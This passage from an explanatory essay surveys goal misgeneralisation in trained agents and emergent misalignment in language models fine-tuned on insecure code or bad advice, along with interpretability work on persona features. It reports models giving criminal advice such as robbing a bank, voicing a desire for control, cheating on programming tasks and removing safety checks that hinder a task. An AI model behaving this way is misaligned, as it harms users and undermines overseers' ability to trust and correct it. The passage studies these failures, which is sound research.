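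| Flight | Alice's weights | Assistant's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Past choice: cost 7, no stops, night | −10 | 9 |
| Past choice: cost 4, one stop, night | −12 | 1 |
| Past choice: cost 8, one stop, day | −13 | 3 |
| New choice: cost 4, no stops, day | −4 | 4 |
| New choice: cost 9, no stops, night | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights rank the first of the three past flights highest, but they rank the new pair differently. Alice had never had to choose between two non-stop flights, so her past choices showed little beyond her dislike of stops.

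Shah and colleagues call it "goal misgeneralisation" when a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for an unintended goal, even though its training feedback was correct. They use "goal" in Dennett's sense. A model's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the model performs well on that goal without further tuning, whether or not anything inside the model represents it. Several goals can therefore fit the same behaviour.

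### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known example in a trained network comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. The levels varied, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore earn the same reward as one trying to reach the right-hand end.

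When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level later collected coins anywhere. When they made the coin invisible to the original agent, its reward hardly changed, which suggests it had been getting coins only by running into them.

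The goal an agent learns depends on the learning method as well as the reward in training. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with a different learning algorithm learned to pursue the coin after training with the coin on the right. That agent kept learning in the test levels, but without any information about reward.

"Go to the right-hand end" is also ambiguous, because the agent might have been heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the end wall permeable. The agent went through the wall all 114 times it got there, which favours "move right".

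The agent consisted of an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped train the actor. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was just left of the wall, and a visible coin made no clear difference to them. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have reached a different answer, wrongly predicting that the agent would stop at the wall.

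Langosco and colleagues also propose a way to calculate which goal a system has. If τ is the system's path through its environment and R is a possible reward function, then

p(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) p(R).

The first factor on the right is the probability that a system pursuing R would take that path. The second is the probability the researcher gave to R beforehand. If every observed path is equally probable under two goals, the evidence doesn't change the relative probabilities the researcher gave them. The result also depends on which goals the researcher lists. The researchers tested the method in a small grid where each candidate goal was to reach a particular square, so the method could not have identified "move right" as the goal. They acknowledge that choosing useful starting probabilities is hard in general.

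### The expert and the anti-expert

Shah and colleagues describe another failure, which nobody set out to produce. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from game to game, gaining reward for each correct sphere and losing it for each wrong one. In training, an expert often showed the right order, and the agent learned to follow the expert. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert and did far worse than one that moved at random, although it could observe its own penalties. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a loss of skill and not evidence of a wrong goal.

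The description "it follows its partner" fits these results better than "it visits the spheres in the right order". It isn't quite complete, because the expert sometimes left partway through a training game and the agent then continued from memory.

Sometimes what an agent has learned falls between the obvious descriptions. Shah and colleagues trained another agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters, and it could pick up shields for protection. Its training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so it could have learned to prefer shields always or only when there were monsters. In games of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters. It then collected more shields than an agent trained on long games, but fewer than it would have if it always preferred them.

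### Which standard makes a goal the wrong one?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. They call this a misgeneralised goal only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines, because an agent meant to seek yellow things would have generalised correctly.

The same question arises in a less artificial setting with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on people's judgements of its answers. OpenAI wanted it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but when a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training included few harmful questions. If so, the goals "give informative answers" and "give informative answers to harmless questions" would have led to almost the same ratings, and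 the model might have learned the broader one.

Shah and colleagues give another explanation. During training, OpenAI told the labellers to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If the labellers would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the model did what its training rewarded, and the fault was in the ratings. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that labellers would have disagreed with one another, and Shah and colleagues leave the question open.

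As with the ten-digit adder that dropped long carries, examining the weights would not settle whether the model's goal generalised wrongly. Testing the model alone can show that it gives informative answers even when they are harmful, but whether its goal generalised wrongly also depends on what the training was supposed to reward. The advice is bad by the designers' wishes either way, but they would need to fix the ratings if those were at fault, and collect more varied questions if the goal generalised wrongly.

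### From insecure code to bank robbery

In the game examples, training produced a goal different from the intended one. Language models can also learn something much broader than their training examples seem to teach. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

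Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 percent of the model's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 percent of its answers to 48 questions fixed in advance. As a control, Betley and colleagues presented the same sort of flawed code as material for a security course, and the misalignment largely disappeared. This suggests that the model learned from the apparent intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

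Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They tested GPT-4o on 44 questions and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong advice in any of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, caused misalignment, but training on secure code or on correct advice in the same subjects did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

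The controls have worked less well on other models. Nadaf fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and found misalignment rates of 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on insecure code, but 4.5 to 8.0 percent after the educational version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers from an online chemistry forum. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, although the most downvoted ones caused more.

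Further training may therefore cause some of the effect by weakening a model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found similar misalignment when they fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training.

### Why the general solution might be easier to learn

"Write insecure code" and "behave badly" both fit the 6,000 examples, so researchers have asked why training leads to something closer to the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns many characters from its original training text, including malicious ones. Strengthening a malicious character improves the model's fit to the new examples by making flawed code more likely, but it also makes other bad behavior more likely.

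They found some support for this with reinforcement learning, which gives a model a score for each answer but no example to copy. Rewarding wrong answers still caused broad misalignment. Since a score carries much less information than a written answer, they concluded that general misbehaviour is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

Zhang and colleagues report that Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow and general solutions and found the general one much easier to reach, by measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution fits the data with a small change to the network, and a stable one keeps working after slight disturbances to that change.

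Zhang and colleagues also searched for a narrower solution, one that would fit the training data equally well but do less harm elsewhere. They fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the step size changed during training. None of the runs achieved this to a meaningful extent, and the apparent differences between runs shrank as the researchers added test questions. The search covered one model and one dataset. It shows that training does not easily reach a narrow solution, but one could still exist.

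These findings make simplicity less dependent on the describer, because experiments can measure which solution a given network learns more easily. That depends on the network's architecture and what it has already learned. People can still argue about whether "behave badly" is a simpler rule than "write insecure code", since the answer depends on the language they use to describe the rules.

### How far the misbehaviour spreads

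Even in Betley and colleagues' tests, most answers were not misaligned, so "it behaves badly" is too broad a description. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) investigated which prompts bring out the bad behaviour. They took 822 prompts from real users, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way, and ran them through models that had not yet been fine-tuned. For each prompt, they measured how far the model's internal activity was from its average activity on the training prompts.

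Li and colleagues found that the further a prompt was from the training data, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were. The correlation averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the original models. A correlation of −1 would mean that distance ordered the scores perfectly. The researchers grouped up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best layer for each model, so distance probably predicts the answer to a single prompt less well.

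The form of the training data also made a difference. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, the code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions. When they added random tokens to the end of a question, which didn't change its meaning, the harmfulness scores for that question typically varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model.

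New inputs can therefore show that a description is too narrow or too broad. "It writes insecure code" wrongly predicts harmless advice about money, and "it behaves badly whatever the question" wrongly predicts harmful answers to distant prompts. How general the change is does not depend on how researchers describe it. It is more accurate to say that the model tends to behave badly on prompts that the original model represented similarly to the training prompts. These prompts do not match everyday categories such as coding or medicine, so a researcher who tested only by subject could easily miss the pattern.

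More tests will narrow the range further, but they will always leave rivals that differ only on untested prompts, as quus does for addition.

### One trait or several?

Even if researchers knew every answer a model would give, they would still have to decide which answers to group together as one trait. Wang and colleagues did not count an answer as misaligned if the model merely expressed a desire for more power, and their definition also left out some forms of deception. The models they trained to cheat on programming tasks scored 0 percent on the main misalignment test. But these models were more likely to answer confidently when they lacked the tools they needed, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of a task. Both results are factual, but whether the models were "broadly misaligned" depends on whether deception counts as misalignment.

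Different training data also led to different kinds of misbehaviour. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control or to violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Someone could describe this pattern as two traits or as one trait that takes two forms.

One proposal is that fine-tuning makes the model play an evil character. To test it, Li and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with models instructed to be evil. In the fine-tuned models, harmfulness fell with distance from the training data. In the instructed models, the correlation between harmfulness and distance averaged close to zero, ranging from −0.66 to 0.69 across four models. This is evidence against fine-tuning causing a complete switch to an evil character. A fine-tuned model might still draw on such a character more for some prompts than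 for others.

### What internal evidence adds

A shared internal cause would be a better reason than a shared label to speak of one trait. Wang and colleagues looked for such a cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare feature activity in GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. They identified ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment. They called the most effective one the "toxic persona" feature because, among ordinary texts, it responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

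This feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, even though the main behavioural test still gave a misalignment score of 0. Misalignment appeared when the researchers raised the proportion. The feature was also more active in the GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and found similar features. Strengthening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent. They traced the features to web text about villains and domination.

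Nadaf looked for the cause in a Qwen model before fine-tuning it. He had the model read the same answers in four subjects, introduced once as a reckless speaker's words and once as a cautious speaker's. The differences in activity lay largely in one small subspace shared by all four subjects. Removing this subspace throughout fine-tuning on bad data reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to 0, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. Adding activity in the subspace to the original model raised misalignment to as much as 45.4 percent.

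These results support the idea that misbehaviour in different subjects has a common cause. But removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned the narrow behaviour without the general misbehaviour.

The common cause may not extend to every type of training data either. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different datasets had very similar internal directions for misalignment. Li and colleagues found the same for datasets of advice. In one model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04.

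They then tried removing these directions from the model trained on medical advice:

| Direction removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 4.5% |
| The model's own | 1.3% |
| The one from insecure code | 15.3% |

If both kinds of training had strengthened the same trait, stored along one direction, removing either direction should have helped. In this model, "misaligned" seems to describe at least two internal changes.

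A single trait also does not seem to fully explain Wang and colleagues' results. Strengthening the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while strengthening a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors. No single feature reproduced any fine-tuned model's pattern of misbehaviour.

Internal evidence narrows the choice of description further than the models' answers alone, because two models with similar misalignment scores can respond differently to the same intervention. The description still depends on the researcher's categories, however. Wang and colleagues selected features by their effect on a misalignment score, and Nadaf built his subspace from a contrast between reckless and cautious speakers. A different score or contrast might have picked out other directions.

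Some internal signs of misalignment also do not consistently match a model's behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on bad and good financial advice. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to an abrupt turn in the direction of the weight changes, but in this experiment the two did not consistently occur together. The model also seemed to recover after 40 good examples, but the good answers were longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, this rapid recovery largely disappeared.

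Fine-tuning might make a model harmful by damaging its ability to keep different characters apart, rather than by giving it a harmful character. Costa and Vicente (2026) consider this possibility in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*. They suggest fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to preserve the original model's questionnaire answers for each of many characters. If the model still becomes harmful but keeps the characters distinct, including ones not used in the training, damage to that ability cannot be the cause.
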